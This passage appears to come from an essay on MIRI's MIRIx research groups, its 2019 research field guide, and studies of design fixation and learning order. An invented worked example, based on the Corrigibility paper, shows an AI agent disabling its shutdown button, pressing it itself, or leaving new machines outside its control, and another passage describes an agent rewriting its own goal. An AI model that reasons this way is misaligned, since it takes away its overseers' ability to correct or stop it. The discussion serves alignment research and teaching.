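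The May workshop was about decision theory, in particular how an agent should judge an action it will not take. If the agent is a fixed program, logic already determines its choice, so any statement of the form "if the program does something else, then X follows" is trivially true, however absurd X is. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture that used proof lengths to separate sensible statements of this kind from absurd ones, and later revised it. MIRI reported that Eisenstat showed both versions were false.

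Later that year, after a successful summer fundraiser, MIRI made "research associate" a paid position for researchers based elsewhere. Its research associates had mostly been unpaid collaborators until then. It named seven people who made significant contributions in the role during 2015. At least three of them, Garrabrant, Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, had been in MIRIx groups.

MIRI also hired four full-time researchers in 2015, of whom only Garrabrant came from a MIRIx group. By November 2017, MIRI was listing Demski and Eisenstat under its own name too. That is a good result for a programme that mainly paid for meetings, if MIRIx was the reason they joined, but Garrabrant and Demski had started meeting before the programme existed. Eisenstat followed the intended route more closely. He attended a local session in February 2015 and a MIRI workshop in May, and later got a job at MIRI. But he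 was already explaining flaws in MIRI's ideas to others at the February session, so MIRI might have noticed him without a group.

### Tel Aviv

The Tel Aviv group started soon after MIRI announced the programme. According to *Tel Aviv Meetup* (2014), the local LessWrong meetup was due to hear short talks on open problems in Friendly AI on 26 June 2014, four weeks after the announcement, and choose some of the problems to work on. The group planned a workshop for 18 July at a makers' space. In *MIRIx Tel-Aviv* (2014), the organisers jokingly apologised to anyone hoping to build a Friendly AI that ran on cold fusion, which did not exist yet.

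Their subject was how to assign probabilities to logical statements for use in updateless decision theory. An agent following this theory acts on the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything, rather than working out its best action again after each observation. To compare plans, it has to estimate what would happen if its own program gave different outputs. This is partly a question of logic, which the agent may not have time to settle.

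Kosoy belonged to this group and was one of two people attendees could call for directions to the June meeting. MIRI later listed her and Joshua Fox as the group's contacts. Fox had been a MIRI research associate, according to The Generalist Engineer's *What's worrying Elon Musk*, an advertisement for one of his talks.

Kosoy attended a MIRI workshop on logical uncertainty in May 2015 and developed a theory of "optimal estimators". The theory defines the best approximation a fast algorithm can give to a quantity that would take too long to compute exactly. It was a second approach to logical uncertainty, separate from logical induction. MIRI credited it to Kosoy and did not mention the Tel Aviv group. Its subject is close to that of the 2014 workshop, but this does not show that the group helped develop it.

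It is hard to tell when the group stopped meeting, because it overlapped with the local LessWrong community. In August 2015, Vladimir Slepnev, who had worked with MIRI on decision theory, was due to speak in Tel Aviv on the same problem of actions not taken. The organisers advertised *Logical Counterfactuals, Tel Aviv* (2015) as a LessWrong meetup, not a MIRIx event. The LessWrong group has at times met almost weekly since then, but it covers much more than alignment, so we cannot infer from its schedule how often the MIRIx group met.

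### Canberra

The Canberra group's meetings are harder to trace than the research of its contact, Tom Everitt. He worked at the Australian National University with Marcus Hutter, who had devised AIXI, the ideal agent that is separate from its environment.

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies agents that are part of their environment. Such an agent's action can be evidence about something the action does not cause. In Newcomb's problem, for example, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a second box, which always contains $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both.

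Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $990,000 on average and taking both is worth $11,000. Causal decision theory treats the contents as already settled, so taking both is always $1,000 better. With these prizes, evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, and so disagrees with causal decision theory, if the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

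Everitt and colleagues extended causal and evidential decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. They found one natural way to extend the causal theory but two ways to extend the evidential theory, because the agent can treat either its next action or its whole future plan as evidence.

In a second paper, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked whether an agent that can rewrite itself would want to change its goals. They imagined an agent meant to play chess through a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives the highest score whatever happens. If it judges the future by the goal it will have then, it has a reason to make the change and stop caring about chess. They proved that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent judges the future by its present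 goal and anticipates how changing itself would affect what it does later.

Both papers are close to MIRI's interests, but university colleagues wrote them and could have done so without a MIRIx group. Canberra researchers had other links with MIRI. Jan Leike attended its workshops in Oxford in November 2013, before MIRIx began, and in Berkeley in June 2015. He and two MIRI researchers then used reflective oracles to solve the "grain of truth" problem, which is how players who learn about one another can each give some probability to the strategies the others really use.

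### Oxford, Cambridge and Prague

At least two different things in Oxford used the MIRIx name. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a MIRIx workshop on what the technical agenda for AI safety should be. FHI's undated notice lists eight participants, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Christiano and Katja Grace of MIRI. They came up with research ideas, comments on existing topics and considerations for setting the agenda. Most of them already worked at research organisations, so the workshop was very different from a reading group for newcomers.

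MIRI also lists MIRIxOxford, with Vladimir Mikulik as its contact. Mikulik co-wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) with Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Joar Skalse and Garrabrant. The paper is about what happens if training produces a system that searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Hubinger illustrated the danger with a system trained to reach the end of small mazes, where a green arrow always marks the end. The system might learn to find the arrow instead. Nobody could tell the difference from its behaviour in training, but in a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, it would skilfully make its way to the arrow rather than the end.

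It is unclear whether the Oxford group had any part in this paper. Mikulik's authorship does not show that it did, because the authors also had direct links with MIRI. Garrabrant was on its staff, and Hubinger had attended a July 2018 workshop for research interns as one of MIRI's participants.

There is even less evidence for the Prague group and the two Cambridge groups. MIRI's list names Tomáš Gavenčiak as the contact in Prague, James Babcock in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and John Aspden in Cambridge, England. It gives no dates, topics or results, so it does not show whether these groups were meeting before 2019.

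### MIRI stops publishing most of its research

In the early years of MIRIx, anyone could follow much of MIRI's research. In 2015, MIRI launched a public forum on agent foundations, where its researchers and collaborators posted 139 times that year. In November 2018, MIRI announced a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, under which most of its results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them.

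The policy accompanied a new research programme that MIRI had begun the year before. Agent foundations was mostly mathematics, but in the new programme researchers tested ideas by building software. One aim was to find a way to produce systems that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. MIRI thought good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute. Previously, the only way it knew to speed up its work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician.

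Soares, writing for the staff, argued that ideas that make AI easier to align might also make it more powerful. Some would be safe to publish, like interval arithmetic, which tells you how large the error in a calculation could be but does not make the calculation faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which helped people discover modern machine learning. Soares did not think MIRI could reliably tell the two apart in advance. He added that researchers who worried about this were avoiding large areas of thought, and that they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

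Soares also doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the findings into a few equations. The comparison also supports publishing, because Maxwell had to read Faraday to do this. An idea too confused to help other alignment researchers is also less likely to help anyone build more powerful AI soon. But Soares was partly concerned about what people might develop from it five or ten years later.

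MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, and would lose some useful feedback from people elsewhere. It planned to work on the recruitment problem, but Soares was not very worried about losing the chance to speed up other people's research. He also wrote that MIRI was no longer aiming to build the field. MIRI had set up MIRIx to find recruits, which the new policy made harder, and to get more people thinking about AI safety, which was no longer a priority.

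The groups still had plenty of MIRI's older, mathematical research to work on. Embedded agency remained a major focus at MIRI, and Demski and Garrabrant had just published an introduction to it. Logical induction, reflective oracles and MIRI's papers on decision theory were also public. The new programme suited engineers better, but those outside MIRI could not see its technical details. Soares suggested that people who shared its aims get in touch and consider joining the staff.

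## The guide on doing research without a supervisor (March 2019)

MIRI introduced its *Alignment Research Field Guide* on its blog on 9 March 2019, four months after announcing that it would keep most of its research private. The guide was for MIRIx groups and anyone else who wanted to get involved in alignment research and would be working without MIRI's help. MIRI based the advice on its experience of why research groups succeed or fail. Abram Demski posted the full text on LessWrong. It is signed only "The MIRI research team", so it is unclear whose experience each piece of advice draws on.

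The guide has two short opening arguments and four main parts. The first part, "You and your research", explains how a person or a small group can do research with nobody in charge. The other parts cover starting a group, how its members should talk to and treat one another, and smaller matters. In an epilogue, MIRI gives readers some questions to think about for about 30 seconds each, ending with "How the hell does progress even get made?"

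### Why start at all

MIRI opens the guide with decision theory, telling readers that dozens or even hundreds of people in similar positions will probably reason much as they do and make the same choices. It recommends that readers ask which policy would do the most good if everyone like them followed it, and what that policy implies for them.

Suppose five people in a city would each like to join a research group, but none wants the trouble of starting one. If they all wait for someone else, no group forms, and if they all start one, each group has a single member. A better policy is for the person with the most free time to start a group and for the others to join it. MIRI allows for this by asking readers to imagine that they are in charge of everyone like them and to work out how they would treat a person with their particular characteristics. MIRI does not want people to feel that they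 are deciding for everyone, because guilt or pressure could then push them into the wrong choice.

The argument is weaker when people's efforts don't depend on one another. If each of 200 readers has a 1 per cent chance of finding something useful, a policy of trying produces two discoveries on average. That is 200 times what one reader would expect to find alone, but it also takes 200 times as much work, so each reader should make the same decision as before.

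It also relies on a disputed view of decisions. Causal decision theory treats other readers' choices as already settled, like the contents of the closed box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who accepts that theory can still ask what would happen if everyone did the same, but won't count other people's choices as a benefit of their own choice.

MIRI then asks readers to imagine moving a solid iron cube one metre on a side. By its figures, the cube weighs about 16,000 pounds and an average person can lift about 100, so moving it would take 150 or so people. The cube's surface area is the limit, because only about ten people fit around it and they can lift only 1,000 pounds. MIRI thought MIRIx groups were one of the best ways to increase the surface area of the alignment problem. It did not want to become a bottleneck, or the authority on how people should think about embedded agency and related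 subjects.

The comparison is imperfect because people lifting a cube all have to lift in the same direction. MIRI hoped for something more like a search party, where extra people help if they look in different places. It did not want a hundred bright people asking the same questions and making the same assumptions.

The guide was in some tension with MIRI's policy of November 2018, when Nate Soares had written that MIRI was no longer aiming to build the field. But outsiders could not see most of MIRI's new work, so telling them not to wait for its lead was at least realistic.

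### Research in an afternoon

MIRI sometimes heard from people who thought even a summer internship was too short for meaningful progress and wondered how anyone could do real research in a single afternoon. MIRI replied that if you can't make progress in five minutes, you can't make it in a million years either, because a million years is made up of five-minute stretches. The argument resembles one of Zeno's paradoxes.

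This shows only that long projects consist of short steps. A particular afternoon may not produce a useful step, and if it does, nobody may notice at the time. The Los Angeles group spent months on failed attempts at the Benford test, and on most of those days an outsider would have seen no progress.

MIRI blamed much of the intimidation on the idea that research has two stages, first learning what people already know and then adding to it. There is always more to learn, and it is hard to tell in advance how much you will need, so the first stage has no natural end. People who doubt themselves can go on studying indefinitely or rely too heavily on established experts. MIRI recommended "throwing out the whole question of authority" and asking what *your* questions are instead of what the field's open questions are. It suggested following whatever seems alive and interesting, and going back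 to papers and proofs when you need them to answer your questions.

MIRI also advised people to put their own understanding ahead of contributing to the world's knowledge, partly because the feedback is faster. You may know within minutes that a step in an argument still confuses you, whereas it can take years to find out whether a result helps with alignment.

People can feel they understand something when they don't, and a group of friends without a supervisor may have nobody who can tell them so. One safeguard in MIRI's procedure is to keep making claims more precise until each is definitely true or false. This should catch many mistakes in reasoning, but it won't show the group when a question they have answered correctly has nothing to do with alignment.

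### The four steps

MIRI set out a procedure for practising this kind of research, alone or in a group, while warning that no procedure suits everyone.

It starts with a list of questions, which a group should write where everyone can see it. The best entries are things you don't know how to do or feel confused about, but you can also list ideas you want to develop or have the group criticise. If nobody can think of a question, MIRI suggests telling yourself, "excellent, I must know how to solve the whole problem". You then explain the solution in detail until you get stuck, which gives you a question. The trick works because most people who have no questions about a hard problem have not yet tried to solve it.

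Next you choose the question that seems most interesting. If there are more than three people, MIRI suggests splitting up to discuss different questions, or the same one in parallel, and agreeing on a time to regroup. The list stays on the wall in case a conversation stalls.

The third step is to clarify what you are curious about by asking what you want and what you think might be possible. In a group, the person who proposed the topic usually begins. If you are alone, you can write down everything relevant that you think you know or don't know, without worrying at first about whether the claims are true or the questions make sense. Then you go back and try to turn each item into a statement that is definitely true or false.

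The last step is to keep clarifying the question by breaking it into smaller ones and making claims about them, informally at first and then more rigorously. Whenever you reach a concrete mathematical result that captures something interesting, or even a concrete mathematical question, you write it up properly, because writing often improves your understanding as well as other people's.

MIRI said that much of its own progress happens in a similar way, and contrasted this with just reading lots of papers or trying to work out from the top down what the whole field needs. Its experience is relevant evidence, but its researchers already knew a great deal of mathematics and worked alongside others who did. The Waterloo group had found that even following MIRI's papers took a good deal of mathematics. A group without that background could still list its confusions, but would find it much harder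 to turn them into statements it could prove or refute.

### Simpler cases and digressions

MIRI advised people to look for the simplest cases that still confuse them. In a complicated case, you often can't tell which part you don't understand. If the case is so simple that it no longer confuses you, you won't learn much from it.

The Benford test shows how useful this can be. Garrabrant asked only about the first digits of enormous powers of 3, which reduced the problem of logical uncertainty almost entirely to learning from frequencies. The group could then see exactly what its earlier methods could not do.

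MIRI also encouraged people to play and get sidetracked. It thought that if everyone in a discussion is curious and engaged, they are building understanding, even when a mathematical puzzle has distracted them from the original topic. The puzzle may turn out to be relevant, and if it doesn't, they have still had some practice. MIRI warned against "dutiful completeness", which means working through every part of a topic after you have lost interest in it.

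A series of simple cases and digressions can lead a group far from alignment. Open Philanthropy's advisers had doubted whether MIRI's own results mattered much for safety, even though MIRI had far more contact with other alignment researchers than a new group would. The guide's closest thing to a remedy is a reminder to keep forming a picture of what you would need to know to solve the whole problem.

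### An invented example: the shutdown button

The following example is invented, but it concerns a real problem in alignment. Suppose that a group writes three questions on its whiteboard:

- Would an AI system let people switch it off?
- Couldn't we just penalise it for resisting?
- What counts as switching off a system that is halfway through constructing a building?

The group chooses the question about letting people switch it off, because most people in the room find it the most interesting. The question is too vague to answer as it stands, so they imagine an agent that gets a payoff of 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it shuts down. Its programmers will press a shutdown button with probability 0.2. The agent can disable the button beforehand, which lowers its payoff by 1, and it always chooses the option with the highest average payoff.

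If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. If it disables the button, it is sure to keep running and gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it disables the button. The group did not have to assume that the agent fears shutdown or has any special wish to survive.

Somebody then asks whether the programmers could reward the agent for accepting shutdown. If it gets 10 for shutting down, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, which is better than 9. Raising the reward to 11 for extra safety makes leaving the button alone worth 10.2, but it also makes the agent prefer that someone press the button. If the agent can press the button itself at a loss of 0.1, it will.

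| Payment on shutdown | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | −0.1 | Disables the button |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | Leaves it alone |
| 11 | 10.2 | 9 | 10.9 | Presses the button |

The payment does not have to be exactly 10 in this example. If the payment is s, leaving the button alone is worth 8 + 0.2s and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent disables it whenever s is below 5. A payment of 6 would be enough, but only because the agent loses 1 by disabling the button. If it loses 0.1 instead, the payment has to be at least 9.5, and as the loss falls towards zero, the lowest safe payment rises towards 10. A more capable system would probably find ways to disable the button with a smaller loss, so the programmers should not rely on the margin.

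In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved general versions of these results. They call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, for example by shutting it down or changing its goals. If the compensation for being shut down is too low, an agent will give something up to avoid shutdown, and their formula for that threshold also gives 5 for the group's numbers. They add that too much compensation is more dangerous than it might seem, because an agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might do something harmful to make the programmers press it.

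Soares and colleagues also argue that if an agent has a reason to deceive its programmers, a penalty for deception encourages it to look for a method that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare using such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They wanted a design that never gives the agent a reason to resist.

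#### When circumstances change

A payment of 10 is right only while running is worth 10. If the agent wins the lottery and running is now worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 and disabling it is worth 19, so the agent resists again. If bad luck makes running worth only 5, leaving the button alone is worth 6 and pressing it is worth 9.9. The payment therefore has to change with the value of running.

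Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way to do this called utility indifference. In a simple version, the agent gets its ordinary payoff for shutting down plus a correction, f:

f = (expected payoff if nobody presses the button) − (expected ordinary payoff for shutting down if somebody does)

With this correction, the agent expects the same payoff whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any of its normal payoff to change the odds of a press. It also shuts down properly when someone presses the button, because the correction is the same whatever the agent does afterwards.

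The group might then ask whether the agent would make sure that the machines it builds also obey the button. Suppose that connecting a new machine to the button lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01, and that shutting down while an unconnected machine keeps running has an ordinary payoff of −1,000. If the agent connects the machine, it expects 9.99 whether or not anybody presses the button, because the correction raises its payoff after a press from 0 to 9.99. If it doesn't connect the machine, it expects 10 either way, because a correction of 1,010 turns the −1,000 into 10. Because the correction offsets the damage that the programmers wanted the agent to avoid, the agent leaves the machine unconnected and gains 0.01.

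The correction can also give the agent a reason to press its own button. Soares and colleagues imagine that running is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches the coin expects 5. It could also build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected payoff without a press is 10. The correction raises the payoff after a press to 10 as well. The agent therefore prefers to build the arm, as though pressing the button after tails could stop the coin from landing tails.

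Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no reason to prevent or cause a press, builds only machines that also obey, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. They knew of no method that did all of this. Part of the difficulty is that the requirements conflict. An agent that behaves exactly as it would without a button won't spend anything on keeping the button working, and it isn't clear how much it should spend. They also had no complete answer to the question about the half-finished building. Stopping the machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking down the building might keep parts of the agent running for days. They expected researchers to eventually describe corrigibility in quite different terms.

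A group could probably get from the whiteboard to the payment of 10 in an afternoon, using only arithmetic, though real sessions are likely to involve more wrong turns. Somebody who had already read *Corrigibility* would know the answer, and would also know about utility indifference and two serious problems with it. This raises the question of whether the afternoon was a good use of time.

### Thinking first or reading first

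MIRI saw nothing wrong with reading papers, even just to get an overview of the field. It advised groups to spend fewer than half of their meetings on existing material. It criticized people who absorb information for its own sake and assume that somebody else knows what they need to learn.

In December 2019, a LessWrong user quoted this part of the guide and asked when it is good advice not to look at existing research. People don't usually tell math students to invent their own math, and someone who tries to invent physics without studying it is likely to become a crank. One possible rule was that the advice suits young fields, but philosophy is old and it still seems reasonable to think for yourself there.

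One person who replied thought the advice was wrong in almost every case, including alignment. They agreed that you don't have to study linear algebra, probability, machine learning and so on before thinking about an important question. But they thought you should have a question almost immediately, and that one of your first steps should then be to find out what others have written about it. They acknowledged that this has a drawback, because working something out from first principles takes you down many failed paths, which helps you understand why the successful one looks as it does, and you can't recreate that experience once you know the answer. But they thought it takes so long that it's almost never worthwhile.

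They did make an exception, saying that anyone who wants to understand a subject as well as possible should never look at the existing research. This is close to the goal that MIRI recommended, so much of the disagreement is about the purpose of the work. Reading *Corrigibility* is the quicker way to get an answer about shutdown buttons, but redoing the arithmetic may be worthwhile if you want to get better at working out such answers. MIRI hoped that its readers would help solve the alignment problem, so its advice succeeds only if their deeper understanding eventually makes up for the slower start.

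Another person suggested thinking about the problem yourself, then reading everything others have written about it, then combining the two. How long to spend on your own depends on how fast you can expect to make progress and how much other people have already made. If many talented people have worked on a problem for years, you should think about it long enough to see why it is hard, but usually not much longer. If few have tried, it may be worth continuing until you feel stuck and don't expect to get unstuck soon. There is little point in starting alone if you don't understand the question or if the answer depends on data you don't have. After reading other researchers' work, you should ask what they understood that you missed, and how they came to understand it.

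Under this rule, the group working on the shutdown button would do the arithmetic first. It would open *Corrigibility* once it realised that the payment had to keep changing and couldn't work out how to do that.

Several people drew on their own experience to support thinking about a problem before reading the literature. One had spent most of a month as a first-year student looking for an efficient way to solve 3-SAT, a problem about whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They knew from the start that it belonged to a class of problems for which nobody had found an efficient method, and they didn't find one either. But when they later studied the theory properly, they kept recognising things they had played with, and could see why the standard techniques were clever. They judged that month the most valuable they had spent on the subject. Another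 person pointed out that comparing your own ideas with the literature shows you where your thinking tends to go wrong, and that you can't do this if you read everything first.

Someone with a background in theoretical physics agreed with the plan of thinking, reading and combining the two, but said that people in the LessWrong and AI safety communities sometimes skip the reading when it is hard. They also thought that failing to combine thinking and reading properly made the culture insular and put off outside experts, for example when people took partial credit for discoveries that outsiders already knew. Reading too little seems a more serious risk for MIRIx groups than reading too much, because a group that has set aside the question of authority may have no one to point out that a problem was solved in 1975, as a supervisor could for a university student.

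A full-time alignment researcher who later reviewed the guide thought this part was the right advice for the many people who feel obliged to understand everything before playing with a question. But they disagreed slightly with the advice to follow your curiosity, because they believed there were ways to check how promising an idea is for alignment. In the shutdown example, the group could check whether its result would still hold if the agent could build other machines, or if it could disable the button with almost no effort. A result that fails immediately in the more realistic case may still be worth having, but the group should know how little it covers.

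### Experiments on seeing examples

One argument for thinking before reading is that reading steers everyone towards the same ideas. Researchers in engineering design have studied a similar effect called design fixation. In 1991, Jansson and Smith gave some designers a problem with an example solution and others the problem alone. Those who saw the example tended to copy its features, even when the experimenters had pointed out its flaws.

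Experience does not seem to protect people much. In *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design*, Linsey, Tseng and colleagues tested 31 people at a workshop in January 2008. Most were engineering academics, and many taught or researched design. They had 45 minutes to think of as many ways as possible to shell peanuts in places without electricity, such as parts of Haiti and West Africa, with a prize for the most ideas. Nine people saw only the problem. Twelve also saw a poor solution, a petrol-powered press that crushed the shells but did not separate them from the nuts. The other ten saw the press along with some help, including useful analogies and a list of other energy sources.

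The people who saw only the press had fewer ideas than those who saw no example, and reused more of the press's features. The difference in the number of ideas was large, at roughly 1.3 standard deviations when calculated from the published test statistic and group sizes. But with only 21 people in the comparison, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2. The extra help reduced the copying, although some of the evidence for this was weak. The participants were only partly aware of the example's influence on them, although Linsey and colleagues had expected this group to be more aware than most.

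A larger body of evidence gives less support for working without examples. In *Fixation or inspiration?*, Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) combined 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced fewer kinds of ideas, and more of their ideas resembled the examples. But their ideas were also more novel, and the more closely people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. The benefits were greatest when people saw a single, uncommon example. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to explore one unfamiliar area deeply instead of exploring the whole problem broadly.

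For a research group, this would favour reading one unusual paper closely over surveying the standard ones. It also suggests that if everyone reads the same paper, each person may do better work while the field explores less. MIRI wanted "a field full of explorers", so it had some reason to accept worse results from individual groups in return for more variety.

People can also become fixated on their own ideas. *Design fixation from initial examples* (Leahy, Daly and colleagues, 2020) reports a large experiment in which half of the beginning engineers saw an example solution and the other half came up with their own first design. Everyone then spent 30 minutes thinking of further ideas. The students who had seen the example stuck to it less than the others stuck to their own first designs. This is partly unsurprising, because two ideas from the same person often have something in common,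 but people who avoid the literature still don't necessarily start with open minds.

In a second 30-minute session, the students used a set of prompts for varying their designs, and both halves became less fixated. MIRI's procedure may help in a similar way. People write down their first five ideas, even if they are sure all of them are wrong, and try to make them work so that they can see what fails. A group can also split up and work on the same question separately. In Los Angeles, Garrabrant had Demski to criticise his ideas.

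### Experiments on trying problems before a lesson

Education researchers have tested the order of thinking and learning more directly. Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, combined 53 studies with 166 comparisons. In each comparison, one group of students tried to solve problems about a new concept before having a lesson on it, and another group had the lesson first. Most of the studies were about mathematics or science.

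Students who tried the problems first did better on tests of whether they understood the concept and could apply it elsewhere. Their average advantage was 0.36 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), so the average student who began with the problems scored higher than about 64 per cent of those who began with the lesson. Trying the problems first made almost no difference to how well students could carry out standard procedures (−0.03, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.15).

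The advantage was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, when teachers closely followed Kapur's productive failure method. Teachers choose a problem that students will probably fail to solve but can approach in several ways, and then build the lesson on the students' attempts. The best predictors of a large advantage included students working in groups, students producing several solutions, and the teacher using those solutions in the lesson.

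Sinha and Kapur also give a much higher estimate of 0.87, which is meant to correct for journals' preference for publishing positive results, although such corrections normally lower an estimate. Their method uses only statistically significant results, which can exaggerate the average when effects differ between studies, so 0.36 is the safer figure. Even 0.36 may slightly overstate the effect of order alone, because in 85 of the 166 comparisons the two sets of students also differed in other ways, such as having different teachers. The advantage was somewhat smaller in the other 81, but the difference was not statistically significant.

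These results support doing the shutdown arithmetic before reading *Corrigibility*, so that the paper can serve as the lesson. They don't support skipping the paper, because every student in these comparisons eventually had a lesson, usually within hours or days, from somebody who knew the answer and could explain where their attempts had gone wrong. A group can find the answer in a paper, but not feedback on its own attempts. An experienced visitor could give that feedback, and MIRI sometimes sent a researcher to a new group's first meeting.

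When a question is still open, nobody can teach the answer afterward. For example, nobody could have told the Los Angeles group how to pass the Benford test. The experiments measured how well students understood established ideas, and design studies lasting less than an hour are weak evidence of whether a group will find something new over several years.

MIRI also hoped to teach a general skill, and thought the best way to become a researcher was to practise independent thought from the beginning. In the meta-analysis, however, the comparisons that tested general skills, such as changing only one variable at a time in an experiment, slightly favoured having the lesson first. So did those with the youngest students, aged roughly seven to eleven. Sinha and Kapur's explanation for the general skills is that students may not be able to tell from the problem itself which of their attempts have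 failed, which is also often true of people who work on alignment without a supervisor.

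## The guide on research conversations

When a group has no supervisor, the listener is usually best placed to notice a mistake, so much of MIRI's advice on group life is about how to talk and listen. MIRI calls its models of the subject half-baked and "true in spirit but false in detail".

MIRI found that research conversations go better when mostly two people are talking. Others can be in the room and the pair can change, but in any five-minute stretch, one person should be trying to convey something and another trying to understand it. MIRI calls them the transmitter and the receiver. The transmitter might have a question, a chain of reasoning, or some background that the others need to go on.

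The transmitter should aim the explanation at the receiver alone. MIRI thinks a discussion is usually worse overall if four or five people can all follow everything. Suppose one member knows a lot of logic and another has never seen a formal proof. An explanation of Löb's theorem that tries to suit both will be slow for the first and may still lose the second. If the transmitter talks to the logician, the two of them may get somewhere new, and somebody can explain it to the other member later.

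Everyone else is the audience, who watch both speakers and try to work out what each is thinking. They look for places where the two are talking past each other, or where both agree that something makes sense but neither understands it. MIRI suggests that the audience should probably speak less than 10 per cent of the words, which amounts to a few sentences in five minutes. Sometimes a person who interrupts becomes the new transmitter or receiver.

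### What the receiver does

The receiver has to do more than listen politely. The simplest technique is to repeat what the transmitter said in different words, so that the transmitter can tell which parts the receiver understood. The receiver can also take notes or draw diagrams on a whiteboard for the transmitter to correct. MIRI wants these notes to be as formal as possible, with statements written in logic and informal arguments turned into proofs. Writing out each step makes it much easier to notice gaps that people miss in speech.

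Receivers also tend to mistake a new idea for a similar one they already know. MIRI advises them to guard against this by finding at least two things the transmitter could mean and asking a question that distinguishes between them. If someone says that an agent "trusts" its successor, they might mean that it expects the successor either to reason correctly or to share its goals. The receiver could ask whether the agent would trust a successor that reasoned flawlessly but had different goals.

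The receiver can also draw out implications by asking "would that mean that X?" This shows the transmitter that the receiver sees why the idea would be exciting if it worked, which helps keep the conversation going. It also tests whether the receiver has understood. If the implication is absurd, they have probably made a mistake and should go back to look for it.

MIRI tells the receiver to put off criticism until the idea is clear. Even if what the transmitter has said contains a fatal flaw, the receiver should assume there is something interesting behind it and help find the intuition that led to it. Early criticism makes it harder for the transmitter to think and speak freely. The receiver should still speak up whenever something doesn't make sense, and keep asking questions until the transmitter has explained the details.

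Once a proposal is firm and seems to make sense, the receiver can start looking for ways to make it fail. The first meeting in Los Angeles produced one such proposal, Garrabrant's method for repairing inconsistent probabilities, which was precise enough to be refuted by an example with only three sentences.

When nobody has an idea to convey, MIRI suggests that someone play a "mischievous Socrates". This person asks about seemingly basic things and tries to show that nothing anybody thinks makes sense, or defends an absurd position. MIRI counts them as a receiver even though they may do most of the talking, presumably because the aim is to provoke ideas in other people.

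### What the transmitter is free to do

The transmitter can make claims that are wrong, even ones MIRI calls "totally fake", as long as they reflect a real intuition. It may help to begin with "everything I'm about to say is totally wrong, but". Most new ideas are at least partly wrong when someone first states them, so a person who had to defend every sentence would often say nothing.

The transmitter can also decline to answer, for example by saying "that's not what I want to think about right now". MIRI wants them to steer towards whatever they find most interesting instead of performing for the group. However, they may avoid a question that would show the idea is wrong. The guide has no rule about when to return to a refused question, but a group could add it to the list on the whiteboard and raise it when it is time for criticism.

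### Why types help

MIRI particularly recommends formal notes that give the data types of the things under discussion. A type is the kind of thing something is, such as a number, a date or a person. Functions have types too. A function that takes a person and returns their date of birth has the type Person → Date.

MIRI doesn't explain why this helps, but types expose mistakes in a conversation much as units do in physics. If one side of an equation is in metres and the other is in seconds, you can see there is a mistake without following the derivation. Types also force people to choose between the meanings of an ordinary word. "The agent" can mean the text of a program, the computer running it or the choice it ends up making, and people can switch between these meanings during an argument without anyone noticing.

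### An invented conversation

In this invented conversation, Ines is the transmitter, Tom is the receiver and Ruth is the audience. They are discussing an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. The agent is a computer program and knows its own code.

"Everything I'm about to say is probably wrong," says Ines, "but I don't see why this is hard. The agent works out what happens if it takes the 5 and what happens if it takes the 10, then does whichever is better."

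"So it has a table," says Tom, "with actions on the left and money on the right." He writes:

Action = take5 or take10

Outcome = a number of dollars

room : Action → Outcome

Ines agrees, then adds, "There's a scanner at the door. It reads the agent's program on the way in and pays an extra $20 if the program is going to take the 5."

"How does it know what the program will do?"

"That's not what I want to think about right now."

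Tom adds his question to the list and goes back to his notes. "Then the room needs more than an action. The scanner has to have a program to read." He crosses out the last line and writes:

run : Program → Action

room : Program → Outcome

He calls the agent's own program p and supposes that it takes the 5, so room(p) is 25. "Now you want to know what would happen if it took the 10," he says, "and I can't write that down. Take10 is an Action, and the room needs a Program."

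"Just imagine that it takes the 10."

Tom can think of two ways to do that. "Do you mean that a different program goes past the scanner, one that takes the 10? Or does p go past the scanner, and then its hand moves to the other note at the last moment?" He writes a new function for each:

swap : Action → Program

room₂ : (Program, Action) → Outcome

With swap, they can turn take10 into a program and put that program in the original room. Room₂ has separate places for the program that the scanner reads and the action that the hand performs. Tom works out the money for each:

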